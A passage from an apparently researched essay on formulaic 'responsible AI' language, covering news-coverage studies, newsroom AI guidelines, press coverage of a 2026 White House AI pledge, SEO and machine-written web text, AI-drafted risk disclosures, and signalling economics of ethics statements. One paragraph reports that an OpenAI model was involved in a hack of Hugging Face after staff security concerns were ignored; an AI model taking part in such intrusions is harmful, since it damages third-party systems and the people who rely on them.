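In the largest of these studies, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 English-language articles published by 115 news sites in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to pick out the articles that described an effect of AI on people or society. When they tested it on 300 articles they had labelled by hand, it scored 0.82 out of 1. The model then sorted the harmful effects into categories from a standard list of AI risks.

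Social, economic and environmental risks received the most attention overall, though noticeably less in India and Israel than in the other four countries. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about criminals and other malicious users, while left-leaning outlets wrote most about social, economic and environmental harm. The study measures which risks journalists cover, so a detailed investigation of job losses and an article with one sentence about them could both count as covering the same risk. It also left out articles behind paywalls, which may include some of the more thorough reporting.

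### Why repeated wording is harder to find

None of these studies compares the sentences in news stories with those in press releases, and two of them removed evidence that could have helped. Ouchchy and colleagues removed 424 duplicates from their 903 search results. Allaham and colleagues restricted their collection to an approved list of news sites, partly to exclude aggregators and press-release distributors. Both decisions make sense for a study of topics, but someone studying repetition would want the discarded items. Even so, the number of duplicates can't be used to measure repetition, because a database may hold several editions of one newspaper as well as agency copy printed by several newspapers.

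At least one press release got through anyway. To illustrate concern about transparency, Ouchchy and colleagues quote a 2017 "article" warning that people must have a say in the values behind algorithms "to ensure AI is developed ethically". It came from Business Wire, which distributes press releases, and was about an AI ethics initiative run by the engineers' association IEEE. So some of the ethical discussion the study attributes to the media was an organisation's publicity for its own ethics work.

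Press offices can also change a message. The abstract of the 2020 paper calls coverage "still shallow", but the introduction to *How We Write About AI Ethics* (2020), a page from the researchers' own university, NC State, describes reporters as "doing a good job" with "room for improvement". A journalist in a hurry would probably have used the university's version.

Researchers could test this directly with fairly little work. They could collect a few hundred press releases about AI, find the news stories that appeared within two days of each, and count the five-word sequences each release shares with those stories. They would need to count quotations separately, since reporters are supposed to reproduce those exactly.

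### Newsrooms' own AI guidelines

News organisations also write rules for their own use of AI, and researchers have compared the wording. For *Policies in Parallel*, Becker, Simon and Crum (2023) approached 207 media organisations in twelve countries and obtained 52 sets of guidelines. They used software to list the five-word sequences in each set and calculate the cosine distance between every pair of sets. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, so a lower figure means more shared wording.

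For comparison, Becker and colleagues did the same with ten sets of general editorial guidelines. The most common distance was between 0.4 and 0.6 for the editorial guidelines and above 0.6 for the AI guidelines, so newsrooms' AI rules were less alike than their older rules. They still conclude that newsrooms borrowed wording from each other, and they attribute the difference to the AI guidelines having had less time to converge. The closest pair belonged to two broadcasters, ITN in Britain and CBC in Canada. The early, widely discussed guidelines of the BBC and the German public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk were at the centre of the main cluster.

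This is weak evidence of copying. The benchmark has only ten documents, and 31 of the 52 AI guidelines are machine translations into English, which could have made different originals sound alike or similar ones sound different. The distances are also surprisingly low, since documents by different authors usually share very few five-word sequences. The peer-reviewed version, *Policies in parallel* (2025), doesn't include the comparison in its methods or findings.

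The peer-reviewed version relies on what the guidelines cover. In *Policies in Parallel*, 47 of the 52 organisations call for transparency about the use of AI, but 39 of those 47 don't specify how staff should disclose it. Forty-four sets of guidelines mention human supervision, and only four mention any way of enforcing the rules. Becker and colleagues describe the guidelines as alike on almost two thirds of the features they checked, but they counted a feature as alike if more than 60% of the documents matched. That isn't a demanding standard, because at least half the documents always match on a yes-or-no question.

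The guidelines are still more useful than most lists of company values. Forty-five state where staff may use AI and 35 state where they may not, which are rules an editor can check. Becker and colleagues suggest that the guidelines resemble each other because of professional networks, conferences and imitation of respected broadcasters. Some organisations refused to share their guidelines because they worried about looking amateurish to their peers, which fits the idea of imitation, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't prove it.

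Later researchers mostly agree about the vagueness. For *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026), the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) reviewed 30 papers, including the one by Becker and colleagues. It found that newsrooms share priorities but seldom turn them into concrete instructions, and that some permit "proper" or "appropriate" uses of AI without defining either word. Nearly all the early policies came from richer countries, and newsrooms elsewhere later borrowed from them without always addressing local problems, such as software that transcribes their languages badly. Kaffee, Atanasova and Rogers put more weight on variety in *Local Differences, Global Lessons* (2025), which found that guidelines at news organisations and universities differ significantly even within one sector.

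### Nine reports on the White House pledge

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which promises internal controls and independent audits. Nine reports on it illustrate how news coverage passes phrases on, though they are not a representative sample. The comparison covers their headlines and short summaries, since many people read nothing else.

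Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and four headlines repeated the phrase:

- Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026), for the privacy association IAPP
- CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*
- Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026)
- Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* accord

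Trump also said the accord was "almost like a constitution". The Jerusalem Post used that remark as the summary of *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, and Basu (2026) put "constitution" in the headline of *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, for Axios. Tom's Hardware quoted a pledge "to build a positive future" later in the headline of *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* used Trump's name for the technology. Only Deutscher's *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026) used none of the signatories' phrases.

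| Report (headline and summary only) | Repeats a signatory's phrase | Lists what was promised | Calls it voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free Press Journal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open Magazine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duball | Yes | Yes | No |
| CBS News | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deutscher | No | No | Yes |
| Basu | Yes | No | Implied ("police yourselves") |
| Tom's Hardware | Yes | No | Implied ("self-police") |
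| Political Wire | Yes | No | No |
| The Jerusalem Post | Yes | No | No |

Eight of the nine news items repeated a phrase, three listed what the companies had promised, and none mentioned in its headline or summary that nobody had announced any enforcement. Repeating a phrase doesn't necessarily mean endorsing it. CBS News put "voluntary" right after "morally binding", and Political Wire called the deal "vague". But Political Wire's whole post was a sentence from the Guardian and a quotation from Trump, and neither described what was in the deal.

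Two Indian publications, Free Press Journal and Open Magazine, each described "four layers" of oversight and listed them in much the same way. Free Press Journal credited the news agency ANI, so both may have used agency copy. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had also talked at the White House about multiple layers of auditing and controls, and two reporters could have independently picked up the word "layers" from him. Free Press Journal's summary called the accord voluntary but also described it as "requiring" the four layers.

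Duball's full article is much more informative than its headline. It quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, promising to advance AI "responsibly and safely", a clear example of generic responsibility language. But it also explains the main terms, reports that no enforcement mechanisms were announced, and quotes a critic who wants legal liability instead. It misquotes the companies' promise that their models won't hack into systems in "unintended ways", as Tom's Hardware has it, by writing "intended ways". That error changes what the commitment requires, which almost no rewording of Huang's promise would do.

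### Reporting that tests company claims

On the day of the pledge, the New York Times published an investigation of OpenAI, one of the signatories. According to Duball's account, OpenAI had ignored its staff's concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before one of its models was involved in a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI software. The reporters had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing. Readers could not have learned this from a statement about responsible development, and the companies did not hint at it in their remarks at the White House that day.

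Allaham and colleagues credit investigative journalists with exposing other harms, including the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud with the help of an algorithm. They also cite the investigation of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would commit new crimes. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared its scores for more than 7,000 people in Florida with what those people did over the next two years. Among defendants who weren't charged with a new crime, the program had rated Black people as higher-risk almost twice as often as white people. The company behind COMPAS disputed the analysis, arguing that a given score meant the same for both groups. The dispute led researchers to show that several reasonable definitions of fairness usually can't all be met at once, so a company that promises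 only to be "fair" hasn't specified which kind of fairness it means.

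## How search-optimised and machine-written text multiplies the formula

Articles that companies publish to attract search traffic often include a passage on the ethics of AI, perhaps only because competing articles do. Language models have made such articles far cheaper to produce, and their output has its own stock phrases. Machine-written text has spread quickly and tends to be repetitive, but the evidence that it has increased responsibility language is mostly indirect.

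### Writing to match the pages that already rank

Search-engine optimisation (SEO) means designing web pages to appear near the top of search results. Some of it is technical, such as making pages load quickly. Much of the rest is guessing what searchers want, and the easiest clue is what the top pages already contain.

Suppose a software company wants to reach people who search for "AI in recruitment". Its writer might work like this:

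1. Search for the phrase and open the ten highest results.
2. List their subheadings. Eight pages have "Benefits", seven have "Ethical considerations", and one has "What our audit of 400 rejected applicants found".
3. Draft an outline from the headings that most of the pages share.
4. Fill in the text under each heading, often to a target length.

If seven of the top ten search results have the heading "Ethical considerations", a writer who builds an outline from common headings will include it before thinking of anything to say about ethics. If only one page reports an audit, the writer will leave that out, because it is uncommon and they have no audit of their own to report. The quickest way to fill the ethics section is with a sentence like "Companies must use AI responsibly and make sure that it is fair." If the article reaches the top ten, the next writer may find the heading on eight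 pages instead of seven. Tools such as Surfer automate much of this process by comparing a draft with the top-ranking pages and suggesting headings, terms and a length.

Google recommends nearly the opposite in its guidance to website owners. It asks them, "Are you mainly summarizing what others have to say without adding much value?", and tells them that there is no ideal word count or number of headings. Since March 2024, its spam policy has also covered sites that mass-produce unoriginal pages to manipulate rankings, whether people or software write them. But Google's ranking system may not reward the kind of page this guidance recommends.

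In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Janek Bevendorff and colleagues tracked 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Higher-ranked pages were, on average, more heavily optimised, had more affiliate links and showed signs of lower-quality text. Affiliate links earn the site a commission, which gives review sites an unusually strong reason to optimise, so the result may not apply to articles about AI.

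Nobody seems to have counted how often "Ethical considerations" appears as a heading, or how much detail follows it. A researcher could use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages going back to 2008, to check whether new articles on a topic reuse the headings of pages that ranked well a year earlier. Without such evidence, the claim that SEO writers copy this particular heading is an inference from how they work.

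Some companies now also write for AI tools that summarise documents. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* calls this "AI engine optimization" and describes a student's study of 36 annual-report sections from four US companies. When a company used less negative and less uncertain language than usual, small investors searched for and discussed its shares more. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (2025) describes an attempt to measure the practice directly by having ChatGPT and Gemini rate how machine-optimised 80 such sections from 20 large companies were. Both samples are too small to show how common the practice is.

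### Why language models write this way

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. In a Pew Research Center essay, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain that some kinds of writing are overrepresented in training, so models can end up using certain phrases more than people do. If thousands of articles about AI end by calling for responsible use, a model is likely to end the next one the same way. It is very unlikely to end with the invented audit of 400 applicants, which only one page mentioned.

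Developers then usually train the model further on human ratings. People compare two answers to the same request, and the training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the one they preferred. A rater who knows little about the subject may well prefer an ending that mentions risks and takes no side, because it seems thoughtful and offends nobody.

Parts of this account have experimental support. Robert Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that training on human preferences made a model's answers less varied than training on example answers alone. That raters specifically reward balanced endings about ethics is a guess, and some evidence points the other way. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found that raters tended to mark down answers that expressed uncertainty. (Admitting uncertainty isn't the same as calling for responsible AI, of course, and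 raters might dislike one and like the other.)

Medical answers show more clearly that models don't always add caveats. Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou (2025) gave the same medical questions and images to successive generations of models and looked for disclaimers. The share of answers containing one fell from 26.3% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025 for written questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025 for medical images.

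The researchers counted a disclaimer only if the answer included a statement that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice. Advice to see a doctor didn't count on its own, so some of the lost caution may have survived there. These disclaimers are also warnings rather than statements of ethical intent. Still, a stock passage almost disappeared within three years, while the basic method of predicting the next word stayed the same. Developers' choices about training and instructions apparently matter a great deal, and the closing line about responsible AI could disappear from a later model's output just as quickly.

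### The vocabulary after ChatGPT

The best-known evidence that language models have changed published writing comes from counting words. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2025) examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts published between 2010 and 2024. They used each word's frequency before ChatGPT to predict its frequency in 2024. "Delves" appeared more than 25 times as often as predicted.

Kobak and colleagues used these gaps to estimate how many abstracts had been written with the help of a language model. If a group of words appears in 35% of abstracts and the trend predicted 22%, then something new has affected at least 13% of them. The estimate is a minimum because a model can rewrite an abstract without using any of the telltale words. For 2024, it was 13.5%. During the pandemic, the unexpectedly frequent words were mostly about subject matter, such as the names of drugs, but in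 2024 nearly all of them were about style.

The new words have also reached speech. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 30,000 machine-learning papers with 1,000 conference talks and found that words typical of language models, such as "significant", had become more frequent in both. Some speakers may have read from machine-written scripts, while others may have picked up the words from reading.

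Peer reviews provide some evidence of when people turn to a language model. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimated that language models had substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for four AI conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline and in those where the reviewers reported less confidence. Researchers often write ethics statements under similar conditions.

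Bestvater and colleagues counted how often 27 AI-typical words and phrases appeared on English web pages published after ChatGPT's release. The rate rose from about 12 per 10,000 words in the first half of 2023 to about 26 in early 2024, and two years later it was still 26. Over those two years, the share of .com pages that their software flagged as machine-written more than doubled. Newer models may use those words less. If so, a fixed list will become a worse guide to machine writing each year.

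The list includes "crucial", "pivotal" and "fostering" but not "responsible", "ethical" or "trustworthy". The last three may also have become more common, but a rise in their use would be harder to interpret because companies and governments were publishing far more about AI regulation and safety in the same years. "Delves" is useful to researchers because nothing other than language models explains why biomedical scientists used it more in 2023.

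The Wikipedia editors' guide to the signs of AI writing covers whole passages as well as words. It lists inflated claims of importance, unnecessary reminders that something is "important to note", and a formulaic section on challenges and future prospects. That section typically begins with praise for the subject, followed by an acknowledgement that it "faces challenges", and ends on a hopeful note. A closing paragraph on responsible AI often follows the same pattern.

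The guide is based on the editors' experience of cleaning up suspicious articles, not on a controlled comparison. Editors can list only the habits they notice, and they warn that people write this way too. A person who has read many dull passages about future challenges may write a similar one.

### Similar answers from different models

If each language model had its own stock phrases, text from companies using different models would at least vary somewhat. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested for this variety between models in *Artificial Hivemind*, using 100 real requests that have many good answers, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models, with settings that encourage variety.

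To compare the answers, they turned each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity between embeddings. Unlike a comparison of word counts, this can give a high score to two sentences that make the same point in different words. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. The metaphors about time fell into two main groups, one built around a river and a smaller one around a weaver.

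Some of the wording matched exactly. When the researchers asked for a description of some iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both produced "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family returned the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", though this match is less surprising because the models are related.

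The scores are hard to judge without a human comparison. Fifty people asked for a metaphor about time would also often choose a river. Randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but those usually responded to different requests, and Jiang and colleagues note that they aren't a proper baseline. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share training data or have learned from each other's output, but they leave the cause open. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones could be more varied.

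*The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) reports an experiment in which people wrote essays and stories on set topics, with or without AI help. When AI did most of the writing, different people's texts on the same topic were less varied than when people wrote alone or did most of the writing themselves. The loss of variety therefore seems to depend on who produces the draft. This matters for a company that has a chatbot write its values page and then corrects the grammar.

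But varied texts can still be vague. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) found that news stories rewritten by AI could become more varied in meaning while losing information from the originals. So a website that used AI to rewrite a press release might avoid repeating its sentences but still drop the names and figures that let readers check it.

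### How much of the web is machine-written

Estimates of the machine-written share of the web range from 10% to about 50%, largely because they count different things. A study of every page in an archive will find less machine-written text than a study of only new pages, since many archived pages date from before ChatGPT.

The most thorough estimate of how much web text AI has written or edited comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, covering January 2019 to August 2026. Bestvater and colleagues sampled 490,000 English pages from the same archive. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a study by Graphite, a marketing agency, of 55,400 English articles and lists. Researchers at Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford studied newly published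 English-language websites, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*.

| Study | Pages counted | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages published since ChatGPT, July 2026 | Over a third |
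| Imperial, Internet Archive and Stanford | New English-language websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles and lists, early 2025 to March 2026 | About half |

All four studies used software that detects AI writing, and this software makes two kinds of error. It flags some human text (false positives) and misses some machine text. The share of machine text it catches is its sensitivity. The share of pages it flags is therefore

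flagged share = (AI share × sensitivity) + (human share × false-positive rate)

Detection errors can be large. Visokay and colleagues set their main detector to flag 1% of human text in standard English test collections. It flagged 4.5% of real English-only pages from before 2022, when almost nobody was publishing machine-written text, and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular websites, which suggests that repeated site templates triggered the detector. The detector also caught only about 72% of fully machine-written English in one large test, and 36% in other languages. The researchers estimated these error rates together with the share of AI text and corrected for them.

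Bestvater and colleagues used a version of the same detector on pages from the same archive, and their figure for English pages is less than a third as high. They report the share of pages flagged, without correcting for missed ones, and they chose a stricter setting that flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, according to the Pew Research Center's methodology. If 33% of English pages are machine-written, the formula implies that this setting catches only about 28% of them. That's possible, but the two studies also included different pages, which probably explains part of the gap. Visokay and colleagues give a margin of less than one percentage point around their figure for English-only pages, far smaller than the gap between the two studies.

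Graphite estimates that the share of new articles written by AI has stayed near half since early 2025. Its earlier study of 65,000 articles, reported in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), used a detector made by Surfer, which also sells SEO software. Graphite tested the detector on articles from before ChatGPT and found that it wrongly flagged 4.2% of them, according to KTVZ, an Oregon broadcaster. Graphite's newer study used three other detectors and reached a similar result.

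Visokay and colleagues, by contrast, found that growth had sped up. The machine-written share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. A steady stream of new articles, half of them machine-written, would keep raising the share of the whole web, but it doesn't readily explain the acceleration. Graphite leaves out pages that aren't articles or lists, such as product descriptions and small-business home pages, so the faster growth may be among those pages.

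Almost four fifths of the increase since 2021 came from the least-connected websites, such as those of local businesses and private individuals. In August 2026 AI had written or edited about 27% of pages on the most obscure sites and 12% on the most central ones. The share was almost 30% on .com addresses and about 6% on American government and university sites. The share of machine-written text that a typical reader sees is probably lower than the overall figure, because people spend more of their time on well-known sites.

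None of these studies counted responsibility language. The Imperial, Internet Archive and Stanford team came closest, testing six common beliefs about how AI text is changing the web. They found support for only two. As the machine-written share grew, pages became more alike in meaning and more positive in tone. Statements such as "AI should empower people" are common and positive, so they would fit this pattern, but so would a lot of text on other subjects, such as hotel descriptions.

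Press releases matter more here than most web pages, because companies use them to announce their good intentions and journalists copy from them. Scimex's *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI* describes a study of corporate press releases, job advertisements, consumer complaints and United Nations press releases. Across the four, the estimated AI share rose from 1.5% to 15% in the nine months after ChatGPT's release. The Decoder's *New study maps rapid rise of AI driven writing across professional sectors* reports that the highest estimate among the 537,413 company releases was 24.3%, on the distribution service Newswire. The figure for the United Nations was 13.7%. The true figures may be higher, because the detector is less reliable on text that a person has heavily edited.

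### AI-drafted risk factors

The most direct evidence that AI makes corporate language more generic comes from the risk factors in US annual reports. Giulia Redigolo of Esade, a business school in Barcelona, and Niccolò Marcarini of the Cattolica University in Milan analysed more than 5 million sentences from 2019 to 2024. They found 38% more AI-generated sentences after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, according to Esade's *When AI writes risk*. Risk sections with more AI involvement were shorter and easier to read, but more standardised, more repetitive from year to year and less specific to the company.

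Investors reacted less to these filings. Trading volumes were lower, prices moved less, and new information took longer to affect the price in the minutes after release. Redigolo suggests that investors may have trouble finding what is new in templated text, or may have stopped reading it closely because they expect to learn little. The researchers found no clear decline in how efficiently the market priced shares overall.

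The 38% is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 10% of sentences to 13.8%, or from 1% to 1.38%. Redigolo's article gives no starting figure. For there to be a relative increase, some sentences must have been classified as "AI-generated" before ChatGPT. Very few companies can have been drafting filings with AI in 2019, so most of those early sentences were probably written by people and misclassified by the detection method.

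Misclassification could also affect the finding about specificity. Some detectors measure how predictable a text is, and standard legal wording is very predictable. If the researchers' method has this weakness, it would label boilerplate as AI-generated, and they would then find that AI-generated text contains a lot of boilerplate. They could check by running the same comparison on filings from 2019 to 2021. If the sentences flagged in those years were also less specific, AI couldn't be the main reason.

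Even perfect detection of AI text would not establish that AI caused a weaker market reaction, because companies choose whether to use it. Irons, in *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure*, found that AI-like text was more common in the disclosures of smaller, younger firms, whose shares tend to trade less anyway. A company with no new risks also has less reason to pay lawyers for fresh wording, and its filing would move the share price less whoever wrote it. US annual reports were becoming more generic long before ChatGPT, so part of the change after 2022 could continue that older trend.

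A convincing test would need a comparison group. Irons had one for the use of AI, because executives on earnings calls read prepared remarks and then answer questions live. AI-like text increased in the prepared remarks after early 2023 but not in the answers. The same people spoke on the same day, so a general change in how executives talk can't easily explain the difference. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compares Italian analysts with foreign analysts covering the same companies during Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT in 2023. The Italians used less AI and issued fewer forecasts during the ban. A similar interruption during the annual-report season would show much more about risk factors than a comparison of the years before and after ChatGPT.

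Other studies of financial writing have less negative findings. *More Than Human* examined earnings calls from 2015 to 2024 and found that AI-generated language was more positive, but that managers with stronger reasons to mislead investors used less of it. *Social Finance in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) found that AI-written content on Seeking Alpha, an investment site with editors, helped share prices reflect information. These studies make it harder to blame AI drafting in general, though they cover other kinds of writing and so don't contradict the result for risk factors.

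*Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) comes closest to testing whether AI adds padding. It compared reports by analysts who had adopted an AI platform from FactSet, a financial data company, with other analysts' reports, before and after the platform became available. It found no systematic change in how repetitive or readable the reports were, possibly because the analysts had company figures for the model to write about. A model asked only for "a risk factor about AI" has nothing specific to include, and neither does a writer who has copied the heading "Ethical considerations" from other pages.

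## What a responsibility statement tells a reader about its author

Suppose a hospital manager choosing diagnostic software reads "We are committed to responsible AI" on a supplier's website. The supplier may be sincere, or it may have copied the sentence from a competitor or had a chatbot write it. The manager can learn something about the supplier from the sentence only if careless companies are less likely than careful ones to publish it.

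### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something a receiver doesn't and sends a message before the receiver makes a decision that affects them both. If their interests differ, the receiver can learn at most the rough range in which the truth lies. The closer their interests are, the more the receiver can learn.

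An invented example shows why. The hospital software's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the supplier knows it. The manager wants trust to equal safety, and so would choose a trust of 0.6 for software with a safety of 0.6. The supplier always wants trust to be 0.1 higher than safety. If the supplier announced an exact number, it would be tempted to exaggerate slightly, and the manager would learn to subtract the exaggeration.

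The supplier can still credibly say whether the number is above or below 0.3. A manager who hears "below" will assume the average of that range, 0.15, and one who hears "above" will assume 0.65. A supplier whose software scores exactly 0.3 wants a trust level of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. At any other score, the truthful answer brings the manager's trust closer to what the supplier wants. But if the supplier wants at least 0.25 more trust than its score justifies, even this rough answer stops being credible, and the manager should ignore whatever it says. Game theorists call that outcome "babbling", as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains.

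A company selling AI usually wants readers to trust it whether or not its product is safe, so readers can learn almost nothing about safety from most statements about responsibility. A supplier that tells a hospital not to use its software on children is easier to believe, because it is giving up sales.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) introduced costly signals to economics. A costly signal requires the sender to give something up. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but they can treat a degree as evidence because able people find degrees easier to get. The textbook chapter *Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems* explains that a signal is informative only if some kinds of sender have to give up less than others to send it.

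Suppose publishing an outside audit would bring any AI company $5 million in extra sales. A careful company would spend $2 million preparing for the audit, because its software already passes most of the tests. A careless one would have to spend $8 million on repairs. Only the careful company would gain by publishing, so buyers could tell the two apart. An advertising campaign about responsible AI that cost both companies $2 million would not help buyers distinguish between them, despite the expense.

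*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure, where a sender can withhold the truth but can't lie, at the other. Generic responsibility language belongs at the cheap-talk end because no event could expose it as a lie. A commitment with a date and a threshold is closer to verifiable disclosure, but how much closer depends on whether anybody will check it and what happens to a company that fails to meet it.

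### How far a statement should change a reader's mind

How much a reader can learn from a responsibility statement depends on how many careful and careless companies make it. If 300 of 1,000 AI companies are careful and the rest are careless, a reader who has not yet seen a company's statement should put the chance that the company is careful at 30%.

Now suppose that 90% of the careful companies and 85% of the careless ones publish a general statement about responsible AI. A specific commitment, such as an outside audit by a certain date, is rarer: 40% of careful companies make one and 10% of careless ones. After seeing either kind of statement, the reader should update the estimate like this:

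chance of being careful = careful companies that made the statement ÷ all companies that made it

| What the reader finds | Careful companies | Careless companies | Chance that the company is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general statement | 270 | 595 | 31% |
| No general statement | 30 | 105 | 22% |
| A specific commitment | 120 | 70 | 63% |
| No specific commitment | 180 | 630 | 22% |

The general statement raises the estimated chance that a company is careful by about one percentage point, and its absence lowers it by about eight. Its presence changes the estimate less because 865 of the 1,000 companies publish it, so those that do are much like companies in general. The 135 that don't are less typical, because 15% of careless companies omit the statement, compared with 10% of careful ones.

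The more widespread a formula is, the more a reader can infer from its absence. If 99% of careful companies and 98% of careless ones published the statement, a reader who thought a company had a 30% chance of being careful would keep roughly that estimate after seeing it, but would lower the estimate to about 18% if it were missing. Companies therefore have a reason to keep publishing the statement even though it barely raises readers' estimates. For example, a supplier that deleted its page on responsible AI might worry customers, including those who had never read the page.

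A missing responsibility statement is informative only if careful and careless companies omit one at different rates. It could even be a good sign if careful companies found the stock wording embarrassing. If 85% of them published it, compared with 90% of careless ones, its absence would raise the estimated chance that a company is careful to about 39%. The real percentages are unknown, and finding them would require a measure of carefulness that didn't depend on what companies say about themselves. A statement may also be missing for an ordinary reason, such as the company being a start-up with a one-page website.

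The specific commitment is much better evidence, though 70 of the 190 companies that make one are still careless. Its value as evidence also depends on its being harder for careless companies to make than for careful ones. If nobody checked such commitments, careless companies could make them freely, and once 35% of them did, a specific commitment would raise the estimate only to about 33%.

A company that has written a sentence about responsible AI can paste it into its annual report and its job advertisements, so a reader who finds it in several places learns very little more about the company than one who finds it once.

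### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

Critics who speak of ethics washing think a general statement helps the company, usually by keeping regulators away, whereas the arithmetic treats it as harmless noise. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, called ethics "the new 'industry self-regulation'", an easy option for governments that can't or won't write rules. In one of Wagner's examples, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly told a conference panel how ethically the company acted. DeepMind had been involved in a scandal over the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis, which the speaker blamed on the British government.

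Wagner didn't reject every ethical framework, and proposed six minimum criteria for taking one seriously:

- early and regular involvement of the people it affects
- independent outside oversight
- openness about why the organisation made each decision
- a stable list of values, with reasons for choosing them
- no use of ethics as a substitute for human rights
- a clear account of what happens when the framework conflicts with the law

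Almost all of these concern the arrangements around a statement, so a reader would usually have to look beyond the statement to apply them. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, makes a similar distinction, giving as an example of "ethics/trustwashing" a company that publishes an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it. (Elsayed counts this as a form of AI washing, a broader use of that term than the one adopted here.)

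In *AI at the service of society*, slides for a European Parliament event, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019) defined ethics washing as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. He was speaking as a member of the expert group that wrote the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI. The group had discussed "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, but the final text included none that were non-negotiable.

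Metzinger blamed industry's influence. According to the slides, 23 of the 52 members came from companies and only four were philosophers. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* also gives the figure of 23 company members, while another count gives only 12, perhaps because it leaves out industry associations. In an op-ed that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines "deliberately vague" but also the best in the world on the subject.

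Metzinger's account is unusually good evidence about motive because he helped draft the guidelines, but he also lost the argument. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) expresses the same disappointment, but Haggstrom had worked with Metzinger on text that the group didn't use. The EU later passed its AI Act, which bans systems that pose an "unacceptable risk", so the guidelines didn't replace regulation in Europe, though they may have delayed it.

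Bietti accepts that companies use ethics as cover but warns against the opposite mistake, "ethics bashing", in which critics treat ethics itself as a public-relations trick. Bietti argues that these critics misunderstand moral philosophy in three ways, seeing it as a façade for bad behaviour, a rival to political organising, or theory with no bearing on practical problems. For Bietti, moral philosophy is a way of examining any policy, including a company's decision to set up an ethics board. Critics are already doing moral philosophy when they say that a face-recognition system treats people unjustly.

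*From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026), a post on the blog Biopolitical Philosophy, comes close to what Bietti had in mind. The post says it is "naïve, and in fact ridiculous" to assume that technology capitalists have a legitimate interest in ethics, and that they typically hire ethicists to rubber-stamp projects. Some companies surely do this, but a reader who starts from this view can hardly learn anything from what a company publishes. If the initial estimate in the example were 1% instead of 30%, even a specific commitment would raise it only to about 4%.

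Harcourt has a different worry, which he calls "us-washing". People who blame AI for reducing human contact to a service may be excusing themselves, since they invented compulsory smiles at the checkout and choose to confide in chatbots. The point about blame is fair, but it doesn't help a reader decide which companies to trust.

### Empty structures and binding words

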